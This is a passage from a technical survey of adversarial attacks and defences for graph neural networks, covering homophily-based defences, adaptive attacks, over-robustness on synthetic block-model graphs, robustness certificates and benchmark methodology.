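The three objections to the degree test apply only partly to this proposal. Like degree, feature similarity is just one property, but it describes individual links and is somewhat related to the class, since papers on the same topic tend to share words. Preserving it can also weaken the attack, as HAO did less damage to some models that had no filter. In Mujkanovic and colleagues' terms, a homophily constraint would be a stronger extra defence than the degree test, and every model in the comparison would get it automatically.

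Suppose a strict version of the rule forbids the attacker from adding any edge that Jaccard-GCN would delete. The filter would then remove only genuine edges, so it couldn't protect the model from any attack the rule permits. The rule would protect a plain GCN just as well. When the attacker is limited only by an edge budget, as in the experiment, the filter at least forces the attacker to use different edges, but this helped very little.

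Despite their different positions, both groups reject success against attacks computed on an undefended GCN as evidence that a homophily defence is robust. They also found the same weakness in different ways. With HAO, the attacker chooses similar features by design. The attacks on GNNGuard had no such constraint, but optimising against its similarity filter still led them to choose similar pairs of papers. The pairs altered in global attacks had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.095, more than three times the figure for attacks on a GCN.

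Their remaining disagreement is partly about the attacker's knowledge. Chen and colleagues assume an attacker who can't see the model, and who can sensibly prefer similar nodes as a precaution against any filter that may be in place. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (2026) similarly assumes that neither side knows the other's model or strategy. It excludes attacks fully tailored to a defence, although it runs one gradient attack in both a transfer and an adaptive version. Mujkanovic and colleagues argue that a defence which withstands a fully informed attacker is less likely to have weaknesses that a real attacker could find, and that the defence's designers should carry the burden of proof.

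An adaptive attack seems the better test of a particular defence, because nobody has to guess which property the defence relies on. SVD-GCN failed for reasons that have little to do with homophily, and HAO was not designed to find them. But we can't tell from the adaptive results whether an administrator would notice the false links. A claim about realistic attackers still needs a constraint beyond the number of edges, ideally one that the researchers choose before they see which defences it favours.

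### RUNG

Hou, Feng and colleagues (2023) tested existing defences with adaptive attacks before designing their own in *Robust Graph Neural Networks via Unbiased Aggregation*. Soft-Median and two similar models held up best, but under large local attacks all of them performed worse than an MLP. Hou and colleagues attribute this to the way a GNN makes the representations of linked nodes more similar.

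Each layer can be understood as reducing a penalty on the difference $y$ between the vectors of two linked nodes. A GCN in effect penalises $y^2$, so the most dissimilar neighbour pulls hardest. Soft-Median and its relatives roughly penalise $y$ itself, which makes every neighbour pull equally hard. A single outlier then does less harm, but each additional false link still adds a full pull, and the error accumulates as the budget grows. RUNG (robust unbiased aggregation) uses a penalty that levels off:

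$$\rho_\gamma(y) = \begin{cases} y - \dfrac{y^2}{2\gamma} & \text{if } y<\gamma,\\[4pt] \dfrac{\gamma}{2} & \text{if } y\ge\gamma.\end{cases}$$

The slope of the penalty is the strength of the pull. The table gives it for $\gamma = 2$.

| Difference $y$ | GCN | Soft-Median and relatives | RUNG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 8 | 1 | 0 |

RUNG therefore ignores any neighbour that differs by $\gamma$ or more, which makes it a homophily defence too. It compares nodes after an MLP has processed their features, whereas Jaccard-GCN compares raw word lists. Ten layers then combine the MLP's outputs along the edges, and each layer recalculates the differences. Two papers on different topics can share a word and still get very different outputs from the MLP, so RUNG is probably harder to get past than a filter on shared words.

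Hou and colleagues ran PGD directly on each model. The table shows percentage accuracy on Cora ML. Local budgets are relative to the target's degree, and global budgets are relative to the number of edges in the graph.

| Model | Local, none | Local, 50% | Local, 200% | Global, none | Global, 10% | Global, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 72.6 | 72.6 | 72.6 | 65.0 | 65.0 | 65.0 |
| GCN | 82.7 | 12.0 | 0.0 | 85.0 | 69.6 | 48.4 |
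| Jaccard-GCN | 81.3 | 17.3 | 0.7 | 83.7 | 68.3 | 49.1 |
| GNNGuard | 82.7 | 30.7 | 2.0 | 83.1 | 70.2 | 51.0 |
| Soft-Median | 80.0 | 62.7 | 8.7 | 85.0 | 75.5 | 58.1 |
| RUNG | 84.0 | 72.7 | 69.3 | 84.6 | 75.7 | 65.1 |

The contrast with the older filters is large, especially for attacks on single nodes. However, RUNG's accuracy under heavy attack is almost exactly that of the MLP. In local attacks it reaches that level by a budget of 50%, at which point the graph no longer improves accuracy. The benefit of RUNG there is that it falls back on the node's own features instead of using the false links.

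RUNG's lead over Soft-Median is small at moderate budgets. If we interpolate between the reported global budgets and stop at 15%, RUNG has an RAUC of about 0.37, Soft-Median 0.36, and GNNGuard and the GCN 0.24 each. Mujkanovic and colleagues also used adaptive attacks, but in their experiments GNNGuard finished clearly below the GCN under evasion, whereas here the two are level. Different settings may explain this, or the newer attack on GNNGuard may be weaker.

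Hou and colleagues checked their adaptive attack by also testing RUNG on graphs attacked using each of the other models. All of these did less damage than the adaptive attack. If any had done more, it would have suggested that the adaptive attack's search had failed. An independent attack would still be useful, because the designers of a defence have less incentive than an outsider to break it, and because RUNG's hard cut-off is the kind of component that can hide useful gradients. The main experiments use graphs where linked nodes tend to be alike, and Hou and colleagues leave other graphs to future work.

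### Other adaptive tests

Adaptive tests have become more common, but they vary in how much freedom the attacker has. The edge scorers GPR-GAE and ProGAP, discussed earlier, both kept an advantage over a plain GCN under attacks designed to account for them.

*Complex network effects on the robustness of graph convolutional networks* examines how the defender's choice of which nodes to label for training affects robustness. It tested a GCN, a GCN with SVD and GNNGuard against an adaptive global poisoning attack on Cora and CiteSeer. In every case, choosing the training nodes with GreedyCover gave higher accuracy after the attack than either of two alternatives. A defender can use GreedyCover with any of the three models, but only if they can decide which nodes to label.

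*RGDM* (2026) generates additional graph structure with a diffusion model, the type of model behind many image generators, before a GNN trains on the result. In its adaptive test, the attacker knows about this process and uses Metattack to alter the augmented graph, with a budget of 25%. Adding RGDM to an existing defence, SG-GSR, still improved accuracy by a statistically significant amount on every dataset. The paper limits its conclusion to these attacks at this one budget. The attacker also alters the graph only after the diffusion model has run. The test therefore doesn't cover an attacker who alters the original graph, choosing edges that lead the diffusion model to generate harmful structure.

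## Perturbations that change the correct label

The accuracy figures so far compare a model's predictions on the attacked graph with the original labels, even though the false edges may have changed which label is correct. Gosch and colleagues measured how often this happens, using synthetic graphs for which they could calculate the best possible prediction before and after an attack.

### Adversarial and over-robust examples

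Let $f$ be the model under attack and $g$ a reference classifier that represents the correct answer. Both of the following definitions require $f$ and $g$ to agree about node $v$ on the clean graph $G$, since otherwise the model has simply made an ordinary mistake. The altered graph $\tilde G$ is then

$$\text{adversarial if}\quad g(\tilde G)_v = g(G)_v \ \text{ and }\ f(\tilde G)_v \neq g(G)_v,$$

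$$\text{over-robust if}\quad g(\tilde G)_v \neq g(G)_v \ \text{ and }\ f(\tilde G)_v = g(G)_v.$$

In an adversarial example, a perturbation makes the model change an answer that is still correct. An over-robust example is the opposite error, where the model keeps an answer that the perturbation has made wrong. A model that gives every node the same class has no adversarial examples, so it would appear perfectly robust under an ordinary attack, but it has over-robust examples wherever an attacker can change the correct label.

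### A graph model with a known best classifier

The contextual stochastic block model generates random graphs. It assigns each node one of two classes by a coin toss, then links each pair of nodes with probability $p$ if they share a class and $q$ if they don't. Each node's features are drawn from a normal distribution whose mean depends on the node's class. The parameter $K$ is the distance between the two means in standard deviations, so a higher $K$ makes the features more informative about the class.

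Gosch and colleagues set $p$ to 0.63% and $q$ to 0.15%. In a graph of 1,000 nodes, a node then has on average about 3.2 neighbours of its own class and 0.7 of the other, as on Cora. For each value of $K$ they generated ten graphs, and for each graph they drew 1,000 new nodes to classify, which they added one at a time.

The reference classifier picks the more probable class of the new node, given its features, its edges and the labels of all the other nodes. No classifier with this information can be more accurate. At $K=1$, the best classifier labels 68.4% of nodes correctly from the features alone and 91.7% from the features and edges. At $K=5$, these figures are 99.3% and 99.8%, so the edges barely improve accuracy.

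### How many edges it takes

Each neighbour shifts the log-odds (the logarithm of one class's probability divided by the other's) towards its own class by

$$\ln\frac{p}{q} + \ln\frac{1-q}{1-p} \approx 1.435 + 0.005 = 1.44.$$

If the classes are equally large, a node with $s$ neighbours of its own class and $o$ of the other has log-odds of $1.44\,(s-o) + x$ in favour of its own class, where $x$ is the contribution of its features. The table shows what happens when an attacker links a node with two neighbours, both of its own class, to nodes of the other class. At $K=1$, $x$ is 0.5 on average.

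| Edges added | Log-odds, $x=0$ | Probability of own class | Log-odds, $x=0.5$ | Probability of own class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.88 | 95% | 3.38 | 97% |
| 1 | 1.44 | 81% | 1.94 | 87% |
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 0.50 | 62% |
| 3 | −1.44 | 19% | −0.94 | 28% |

Two false edges cancel the two genuine ones, so the decision depends only on the features. A third false edge changes the correct label unless the features contribute more than 1.44, which happens for about one such node in six at $K=1$.

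Deleting an edge to a node of the same class also reduces support for the current label by 1.44. Gosch and colleagues prove that adding other-class edges and deleting same-class ones, in any combination, is the fastest way to change the correct label. The attacker can choose any nodes of the other class, because the reference classifier uses the neighbours' labels and not their features, but the choice matters a great deal for a GCN.

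### Common budgets allow label changes

The next table shows the percentage of nodes whose correct label changes when the attacker uses the whole budget on edges to the other class.

| Edges per node | $K=0.5$ | $K=1$ | $K=2$ | $K=3$ | $K=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.2 | 9.1 | 4.4 | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 53.8 | 46.8 | 28.8 | 14.3 | 1.7 |
| Degree | 60.0 | 55.4 | 39.6 | 21.9 | 3.2 |
| Degree + 2 | 100 | 99.4 | 80.5 | 51.7 | 9.1 |

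Nettack's budget is the degree plus two, so at $K=1$ it allows an attacker to change the correct label of practically every target. A model that withstood every three-edge attack at $K=1$ would misclassify 46.8% of the nodes after these changes. The percentages do not show what share of permitted graphs have a changed label, or whether a given attack would choose one of them. The stricter local limit of half the degree avoids most of the problem. If all of a node's neighbours share its class, at least half of their combined weight remains, and only unusually misleading features could then change the correct label.

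Tests on node degrees don't help reduce over-robustness. Gosch and colleagues ran Nettack with and without its degree test on a second kind of synthetic graph, whose degrees follow a power law, and found almost no difference.

Edges between nodes with similar features can also change the correct label. One of their attacks links each target to the other-class nodes whose features are closest to its own. They argue informally that, in a large graph, this hardly changes node-centric homophily. Yet at $K=1$, three such edges change the correct label of 46.8% of nodes, almost the same share as three edges to the most dissimilar nodes (46.9%). Requiring false neighbours to resemble the target can therefore make an attack harder to detect without preserving the label. The experiment covers edges between existing nodes, whereas HAO, the homophily penalty of Chen and colleagues, applies to injected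 nodes. Injected nodes have no original label, so the same effect cannot be calculated for them.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, consider a distance under which every input is closer to all inputs with its own label than to any input with a different label. Anyone with this distance could classify an input perfectly by copying the label of its nearest labelled example. Finding such a distance is therefore as hard as solving the classification task. An edge budget can still be a reasonable approximation, but we shouldn't expect it, or any other simple distance rule, to match the boundary between labels exactly.

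### How much measured robustness is over-robustness

To put a number on the problem, Gosch and colleagues count how many edge changes each prediction survives, divide by the node's degree, and average over all nodes. They call the result $R(f)$. A second average, $R(f,g)$, counts only the changes made before the correct label changes. The over-robust share is

$$R^{over} = 1 - \frac{R(f,g)}{R(f)}.$$

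Suppose a model's prediction for the node with two neighbours stays the same when up to four false edges are added, but the correct label changes at the third. The node contributes $4/2 = 2$ to the first average and $2/2 = 1$ to the second, so half of its measured robustness is over-robustness.

In the main experiments, the budget equals the target node's degree. At $K=0.5$, under the attack that links targets to similar nodes, 30.3% of a GCN's measured robustness was over-robustness, compared with 35.6% for an MLP. Changing edges never changes an MLP's prediction, so no model can have a higher share than the MLP when the attack chooses edges independently of the model. The GCN is close to that maximum because the added neighbours have features similar to the target's, so averaging them in barely changes its prediction.

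Nettack picks edges that mislead its surrogate model, so the GCN's prediction often changes before the correct label does. Under Nettack, only 11.4% of the GCN's robustness was over-robustness. This share also shrinks as the features become more informative. Under the weaker attack, it fell to 14.1% at $K=2$ and 0.4% at $K=5$.

Part of the gap arises because the reference classifier is given the labels of the target's neighbours, while a trained GNN receives only their features. If a neighbour of the other class has features typical of the target's class, the GNN cannot identify the neighbour's class. Measured against a reference classifier without those labels, GNNs would presumably show less over-robustness.

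### Adding the neighbours' labels

Label propagation uses the known labels and the edges, and no features. It starts with a table $Y$ that has a 1 for the class of each labelled node and zeros elsewhere, and repeatedly computes

$$F^{t} = \alpha D^{-1/2} A D^{-1/2} F^{t-1} + (1-\alpha)\,Y.$$

The matrix $D$ holds the node degrees, so the first term averages over neighbours with nearly the same weights as a GCN. The second term pulls each node back towards its starting values. To combine the method with a GNN, Gosch and colleagues replace the unlabelled nodes' zeros with the GNN's predicted class probabilities.

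Suppose a target has two neighbours of its own class and three false ones of the other class, all labelled, and every node involved has five links. The GNN still gives the old class a probability of 0.7. With $\alpha = 0.7$, the first round gives the old class $0.7 \times \frac25 + 0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.49$ and the other class 0.51. The combined prediction therefore changes, even if the false neighbours' features are indistinguishable from the genuine ones'.

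The table shows the over-robust share in percent at $K=0.5$, with and without label propagation (LP).

| Model | Similar nodes | Similar nodes, with LP | Nettack | Nettack, with LP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 35.6 | 14.8 | 26.4 | 6.9 |
| GCN | 30.3 | 20.9 | 11.4 | 3.6 |
| APPNP | 30.1 | 22.0 | 10.1 | 5.6 |
| GraphSAGE | 32.3 | 21.2 | 17.7 | 7.4 |
| LP alone | 13.7 | – | 5.4 | – |

Label propagation also raised the GCN's accuracy on clean graphs from 71.5% to 86.1% at $K=0.5$, but lowered it by about one percentage point at $K=3$ and above. It often improved resistance to genuinely adversarial changes. An MLP with label propagation was the most robust model under Nettack for $K$ up to 3, the range in which the edges mattered.

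Reducing over-robustness doesn't have to lower accuracy. Gosch and colleagues prove that minimising ordinary errors together with both kinds of robustness error leads to the best possible classifier, provided that classifier is among the models available. Low robustness error alone doesn't guarantee accuracy, so robustness scores should be reported with accuracy. For example, a classifier that always gives the opposite answer to $g$ has no adversarial or over-robust examples, because both definitions apply only to nodes that the classifier gets right on the clean graph.

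### Strong and weak attacks rank models differently

Researchers usually compare defences to see which model ranks highest. Gosch and colleagues found that the ranking under strong attacks was nearly the same whether or not they corrected for label changes, and only models that were already close changed places. One of these attacks, GR-BCD, follows the attacked model's own gradient. Under this attack, a GCN's over-robust share was only 7.6% at $K=0.5$ and 3.9% at $K=1$.

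The ranking can reverse under a weak attack such as DICE, which links targets to random nodes of the other class. By the usual measure, label propagation was by far the least robust method against DICE, but after the correction it was the most robust at $K=0.5$ and below. The usual measure had penalized it for changing its prediction when the correct label changed, and had rewarded less responsive models for keeping theirs.

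Transfer attacks are often weak against a homophily defence, so the defence may keep its old predictions well after the edges have changed enough that the predictions should change too. This is another reason to prefer adaptive attacks.

### Are homophily defences over-robust?

Gosch and colleagues tested no models that remove edges between dissimilar nodes, and they leave open what kind of robustness existing defences improve. Any claim about which kind homophily defences improve is therefore an inference from the models they tested.

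At $K=1$, the over-robust share of an MLP was 30.7% under the attack with similar nodes and 28.4% under Nettack. A filter that deletes every new link at a node leaves the model with the same information as before, so the model should keep its old prediction, as an MLP does. Jaccard-GCN and RUNG came close to an MLP's accuracy in the heavy attacks described earlier.

A filter keeps links to similar neighbours, but their features support the old class, so the GNN behind the filter may not change its prediction in this case either. Running Jaccard-GCN or GNNGuard on the block model, with cosine similarity in place of shared words, would test both cases directly.

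The finding that strong attacks give reliable rankings is less reassuring for models whose predictions are hard to change. Strong attacks reduce over-robustness by changing the model's prediction early, which they can't do to a model that ignores the edges, such as an MLP. At $K=2$, the MLP's over-robust share was 19.2% under Nettack and 19.3% under the weaker attack. A defence that withstands every adaptive attack could have the same problem. RUNG kept most of its accuracy when the attacker could change twice as many edges as each target had. In the block model at $K=1$, a budget of that size would change almost every correct label, but nobody knows how many it changes on Cora ML.

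There is a serious objection to calling this a fault. If a fraudster attaches false links to an honest user, the user remains honest, and a model that ignores the links classifies the user correctly. The reference classifier treats every link as genuine, so by its standard the same model is over-robust. But a model usually has no information about why a link appeared. Gosch and colleagues mention an attacker who takes over a normal account and tries to stay undetected. In that case the new links are evidence of a real change, and a model that ignores them misses the attack. Whether over-robustness does harm depends on which of these situations is more common, and counting the predictions that stay the same under perturbation doesn't show which one is.

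### Indirect evidence from citation networks

The block model is simple, with two classes, normally distributed features and no power-law degrees. The experiments cover only evasion attacks on newly added nodes. Over-robustness was about as high on the synthetic graphs with power-law degrees, so the degree distribution is probably not the main concern. A bigger concern is that over-robustness depends heavily on $K$, which has no obvious value for a real citation network.

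Gosch and colleagues had no reference classifier for Cora-ML, so they could only count how many added links it took to change a prediction. They linked each test paper to similar papers on one wrong topic, adding up to 128 links, and repeated this for every wrong topic. For papers with one genuine link, the median GCN prediction withstood more than ten false links. With only 20 training labels per topic, predictions for one-link papers withstood an average of more than 40 false links to the least effective wrong topic. This held on Cora-ML, Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed.

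It generally took fewer than half as many links to change the prediction of label propagation alone as to change the GCN's. With most of the Cora-ML papers labelled, label propagation's accuracy was 84.0%, compared with 87.1% for the GCN. Combining the two methods lowered the GCN's resistance and left its accuracy about the same, at 86.7%. Much of the GCN's resistance therefore seems unnecessary for accuracy. This is consistent with over-robustness but doesn't prove it, because a theory paper with ten false links to papers on genetic algorithms still has the text of a theory paper. Gosch and colleagues only conjecture that the most resistant quarter of predictions are over-robust.

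### Tasks where the new answer is known

*Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* (Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann, 2023) notes that researchers rarely know the true label after a perturbation, so most tests of this kind have used simple synthetic data or human judges. The true label can be determined for some mathematical problems. In *Generalization of Neural Combinatorial Solvers Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, Geisler, Sommer and colleagues (2021) attacked GNNs that solve such problems, using only changes whose effect on the answer they could prove.

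The first problem is satisfiability, which asks whether some choice of true and false values makes a formula true. Take the formula

$$(a \lor b \lor \neg c) \land (a \lor c),$$

where $\lor$ means "or", $\land$ means "and" and $\neg$ means "not". It is true if $a$ and $c$ are true and $b$ is false. The attacker may add or remove terms as long as every bracket keeps at least one term that this known solution makes true. Reducing the first bracket to $a$ is allowed, and the formula stays satisfiable. Reducing it to $\neg c$ is not allowed, although the new formula happens to have a different solution. The rule thus excludes some harmless changes, but it never lets through one that changes the answer.

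NeuroSAT, the GNN under attack, represents a formula as a graph with an edge between each bracket and each of its terms, so the attacker is again adding and deleting edges. Changing 0.2% of the terms reduced its accuracy on satisfiable formulas to below 50%, and changing 5% reduced it to below 20%. Random changes had almost no effect. These failures are adversarial in the strict sense because the changes did not alter the correct answer.

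In the travelling salesperson problem, the task is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. The attack adds cities, which changes the correct answer. Suppose cities $P$ and $Q$ are neighbours on the best route and 10 km apart. The attacker adds a city $Z$ that is 6 km from $P$ and 5 km from $Q$, so visiting it between them adds 1 km to the route. If visiting $Z$ between any other two cities would add more than 1 km, the new best route is the old one with $Z$ inserted between $P$ and $Q$. In problems with 20 cities, five added cities were enough to make a GNN's routes more than 2% longer than the best ones. A model can't do well on this test by repeating its old answer, since the old route leaves out the new cities.

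Geisler and colleagues don't need a small perturbation budget to keep the labels valid, because the rules guarantee the correct answer however much the problem changes. Citation and social networks have no such rules. The experiments by Geisler and colleagues show how to test robustness when the correct labels are known, but they provide no evidence about homophily defences.

### What a certificate guarantees

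A robustness certificate is a proof that no change within a given budget can alter a model's prediction. Mujkanovic and colleagues point out that it gives a lower bound on robustness. But if the budget includes changes that alter the correct label, the certificate guarantees that an initially correct prediction will be wrong after them.

Tramèr and colleagues showed this on images of handwritten digits. One model was certified to classify 87% of the test images correctly even if every pixel changed by up to 0.4 (on a scale from 0 to 1). They altered images within this limit so that human judges saw a different digit. The model agreed with the judges on 60% of the images altered by an algorithm and on only 12% of those altered by hand. The certificate was mathematically valid, but it always counted the original digit as correct.

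Li and Wang (2025), in *AGNNCert*, certify graph models against much larger changes. Their method distributes the edges over many subgraphs, classifies the node in each one, and takes a vote. Any changed edge can affect at most one vote. If the leading class has $c_a$ votes and the next has $c_b$, the result therefore survives about

$$M = \frac{c_a - c_b}{2}$$

changed edges (slightly fewer in the case of some ties). With this method, about 70% of nodes keep a provably correct prediction after 200 arbitrary edge changes, where "correct" again refers to the original label.

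On a graph like Cora, 200 edges could replace all the links of a typical paper many times over. Wherever edges carry information about the class, the budget therefore almost certainly includes graphs in which the correct label has changed, although Li and Wang do not examine this. The voting scheme suggests why the guarantee can be so large. A margin of 200 edges requires a lead of at least 400 votes, and so at least 400 subgraphs. A node with four links has a neighbour in at most four of them. In the rest, the GNN can use only the node's own features, so the certified prediction is close to what an MLP would give.

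Counting edges can also understate how many graphs a certificate covers. Schuchardt and colleagues observe that renumbering a graph's nodes may change many entries of its adjacency matrix, though the graph is the same. A GNN's predictions don't depend on the numbering, so a certificate for five changed edges also covers every renumbered version of the graphs within that budget. Raising the budget enough to include these versions would also let in graphs with a different meaning.

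In the block model at $K=1$, a certificate for a single edge change at the target would cover a changed label for 9.1% of nodes, and a certificate for three changes would do so for nearly half.

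## How benchmarks measure robustness and what distorts the results

A benchmark runs many attacks against many defences under the same rules so that the results are comparable. The rules set the attacker's limits, which nodes are attacked and how results are scored, and each of these choices can change a defence's ranking. Zheng and colleagues released the first large benchmark of this kind for graphs, the Graph Robustness Benchmark (GRB), in 2021. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, by Ngo, Alom and colleagues, followed in May 2026 and is much larger.

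### Injected nodes in the Graph Robustness Benchmark

GRB supports attacks on existing edges, but its published leaderboards are for injection attacks. A model trains on a trusted graph, then classifies nodes it has never seen while an attacker adds malicious nodes around them. Zheng and colleagues took the idea from the 2020 KDD Cup competition, where defenders had the test nodes, without their labels, during training. GRB withholds the test nodes until the attack so that defenders can't memorise the genuine ones.

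The benchmark by Zheng and colleagues uses five graphs, ranging from a cleaned-up version of Cora with 2,680 papers to Aminer, an academic network with 659,574 nodes. They set aside the 5% of nodes with the most links and the 5% with the fewest, divide the rest into three equal groups by number of links, and draw test nodes from each. On Cora this gives three test groups of 268 papers. The attacker may add 20 papers to attack one group, or 60 to attack all three, and each added paper can have up to 20 links. This allows up to 400 false links per group, or about 1.5 for every test paper. Papers in the group with the fewest links have 1.53 genuine links on average, so the attacker can roughly double their neighbourhoods.

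The remaining rule limits every feature of an injected paper to between −0.94 and 0.94, the range found in the data. An injected paper may have all 302 features at their limits and need not resemble any paper it links to. This should favour a homophily defence, since the best one in Chen and colleagues' tests on Cora kept about 83% accuracy when the attacks ignored similarity.

Zheng and colleagues deliberately kept the rules simple because they expected elaborate constraints to become obsolete. They thought attackers would adopt stricter constraints themselves once a defence could reliably identify malicious nodes, as Chen and colleagues did with their homophily penalty. Zheng and colleagues also expected that tailoring an attack to one defence could weaken it against others, and the penalty did weaken some attacks on models without a filter.

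### Where homophily defences rank

All the gradient-based injection attacks in GRB are transfer attacks computed on an undefended GCN. A defence's score is a weighted average of its accuracies, sorted from lowest to highest so that the most damaging attack counts most:

$$s = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i/i^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} 1/i^2}, \qquad a_1 \le a_2 \le \dots \le a_n.$$

Five attacks and the clean graph give six accuracies, and the lowest gets about two thirds of the weight. The table shows three of the top ten models for Cora, with all test papers under attack. RND injects papers with random features, and SPEIT is the attack that won the 2020 competition. GATGuard combines GNNGuard with a graph attention network (GAT), which learns how much weight to give each neighbour.

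| Rank | Model | No attack | RND | PGD | FGSM | TDGIA | SPEIT | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | RobustGCN, adversarial training | 86.07 | 85.36 | 85.60 | 85.01 | 84.43 | 85.21 | 84.65 |
| 9 | GATGuard | 65.67 | 65.67 | 65.67 | 65.67 | 65.67 | 65.67 | 65.67 |
| 10 | GCN, layer normalisation | 83.58 | 81.34 | 78.21 | 77.60 | 72.58 | 59.45 | 64.82 |

GATGuard's accuracy is the same in every column, so apparently no injected paper changes any of its predictions. But on the clean graph it scores 18 points lower than the GCN in the last row, probably because it also deletes or ignores most of the genuine links. Its 65.67% is not far above the 61.75% that Chen and colleagues measured for an MLP on Cora, and GRB includes no MLP for comparison. The normalised GCN is more accurate than GATGuard under four of the five attacks but ranks below it, because SPEIT alone determines most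 of the GCN's score. Someone who expects the worst attack might accept that trade, but a reader who sees only the ranks wouldn't know about it.

On CiteSeer, GATGuard and the GCN version of GNNGuard come fourth and fifth, again with accuracies that hardly change under attack. So the loose rule on features did not put homophily defences at the top. If the filter in GRB had kept about 83% accuracy, as the best one did against different attacks in Chen and colleagues' experiments, it would have come third on Cora. Its low rank seems to reflect this version of GNNGuard more than filtering in general. Zheng and colleagues also could not run GNNGuard on the largest graphs, because its code compares all pairs of nodes.

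Adversarial training ranks first on Cora, CiteSeer and Aminer, but it has the advantage of training under conditions close to those of the test. Zheng and colleagues repeatedly inject nodes during training with FGSM, one of the five test attacks. They use the same link limits and feature ranges as in the test, and the same number of injected nodes as in an attack on a single test group. A real defender would have to guess these settings. The resulting models also withstand SPEIT and TDGIA, so their robustness extends beyond FGSM, but neither of those attacks tries to make injected nodes resemble their neighbours.

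### A benchmark of 453,461 training runs

Ngo and colleagues study attacks that change edges to alter the prediction for a single target. They compare six published attacks and a naive one of their own on four undefended GNNs and nine defences. The datasets are Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed, where linked nodes usually share a label; the Wikipedia networks Chameleon and Squirrel, where they usually don't; and the arXiv network. The attacker can change one to five edges, either before or after training. The gradient attacks use a GCN or a simplified version of it as the surrogate.

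More than three quarters of the runs were used to choose model settings. Earlier papers often attacked models with fixed settings, while someone who deploys a model would normally tune it first. Tuning changed attack success rates by 5.2 percentage points on average and by as much as 19 in individual cases. On Cora and CiteSeer, the tuned models were generally easier to attack. Ngo and colleagues chose the settings that gave the best accuracy on clean validation nodes, and a model that gets more information from its edges may also give an attacker more to exploit. Mujkanovic and colleagues tuned their models for robustness instead, so "tuned GCN" refers to different models in the two studies.

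The amount of tuning also varied. For each split of the data, the search covered 2,187 combinations of settings for a GCN, 48 for GNNGuard and 6 for Jaccard-GCN. On the arXiv network, only three attacks and two undefended models finished within a limit of 120 hours, so the rankings of defences come from graphs with fewer than 20,000 nodes. Two defences, RUNG and GCORN, exceeded the limit even on PubMed.

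### Which nodes come under attack

Many papers follow Nettack in testing 40 target nodes: ten that the model classifies with the largest margin, ten with the smallest, and 20 chosen at random. The margin is how far the correct class's score exceeds the next highest. Ngo and colleagues argue that this selection contains too few well-connected nodes. They use 50 targets, ten each with the highest degree, lowest degree, largest margin and smallest margin, plus ten chosen at random.

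Choosing targets partly by degree lowered attack success rates by 9.8 percentage points on average, and by 26 points for PR-BCD against a GCN on PubMed with three changed edges. PR-BCD is a gradient attack that searches random blocks of node pairs, like LR-BCD but without its local limits. Under three of the strongest attacks, undefended models misclassified on average 88% of targeted Cora papers with one link, 61% with five and 6% with fourteen. The decline is uneven, with 47% at twelve links, probably because few papers have that many.

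GRB shows the same pattern for injection attacks. SPEIT lowered the normalised GCN's accuracy from 79% to 48% on the Cora papers with the fewest links, but only from 90% to 89% on those with the most. The attacker could add the same number of false links in both cases.

Ngo and colleagues conclude that high-degree nodes are inherently more robust, and that most current attacks may be of little use in large real networks, where nodes have many links. Their attack budget affects this conclusion because it is capped at five changes, whatever the target's degree. Five false links outnumber the genuine links of a typical Cora paper but are a small fraction of the links of a node with a hundred neighbours. Nettack's original budget grows with the target's degree, and under that budget the attack also succeeded against nearly all high-degree nodes. Attacking a high-degree node takes more false links,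 which protects the node if links are hard to create, but much less if the attacker can create them in bulk, as with fake accounts that follow a celebrity.

Neither selection of targets gives the share of all nodes that an attack would fool. The ten best-connected nodes are 0.4% of Cora but a fifth of the sample in the 2026 benchmark, and the nodes closest to a wrong prediction make up another fifth. Only the ten random targets are a fair sample of the correctly classified nodes. Ngo and colleagues choose each model's 50 targets from the nodes it classifies correctly, so the targets differ between models, and two defences with the same misclassification rate may have protected quite different nodes. The results by type of node are more informative than the combined rate and could be reweighted to match the graph.

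### GNNGuard and the naive attack

On the three graphs where linked nodes usually share a label, GNNGuard performs clearly best. With one changed edge, it misclassifies an average of 5.0% of targets after an evasion attack and 5.9% after a poisoning attack. With five changed edges, it misclassifies an average of 17.6% across both settings, compared with 33.2% for RUNG and 50.9% for Jaccard-GCN. GNNGuard's lead over Jaccard-GCN is surprising because both look for dissimilar neighbours, though GNNGuard also reweights the links it keeps.

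The naive attack, L¹D-RND, uses neither gradients nor a surrogate. It works as follows:

1. It tosses a coin to decide whether to add or delete an edge.
2. To add one, it draws a random sample of nodes that are not linked to the target and links the target to the one with the highest degree.
3. To delete one, it draws a random sample of the target's original neighbours. It scores each by adding up the absolute feature values of that neighbour and its own neighbours, which on Cora amounts to counting their words, and deletes the link to the neighbour with the highest score.

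On Cora, the naive attack took 0.17 seconds to attack 50 targets with one change each, compared with 20 seconds for Nettack and 159 for PR-BCD. It still did the most damage in 19 of 45 evasion settings with a defence and 18 of 45 poisoning settings. The 45 settings combine three graphs, five budgets and only three of the nine defences. Much of the count probably comes from one defence, GRAND, against which the naive attack was the strongest in 26 of 30 cases.

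The table gives the percentage of targets misclassified on Cora after one edge change at test time. The averages cover all seven attacks. ElasticGNN smooths the nodes' vectors along edges but allows a few large differences between neighbours.

| Model | Nettack | Naive attack | Average | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 29.6 | 13.2 | 26.7 | 32.1 |
| ElasticGNN | 23.5 | 12.7 | 22.5 | 24.7 |
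| Jaccard-GCN | 23.5 | 12.0 | 20.8 | 24.8 |
| GRAND | 12.7 | 34.1 | 16.3 | 34.1 |
| GNNGuard | 6.8 | 6.3 | 7.4 | 8.4 |

GRAND has the second-best average of the nine defences on Cora, but against the strongest attack it does worse than an undefended GCN. With five changes, the naive attack fools it on 72.0% of targets, and Nettack fools it on 51.7%. An attacker picks whichever attack works best, so the last column, which shows the strongest attack, is more useful than the average. GRB's weighted score mostly avoids this problem. If we apply the same weights to these misclassification rates, GRAND scores 27.3 and falls behind Jaccard-GCN, which scores 24.0 (lower is better).

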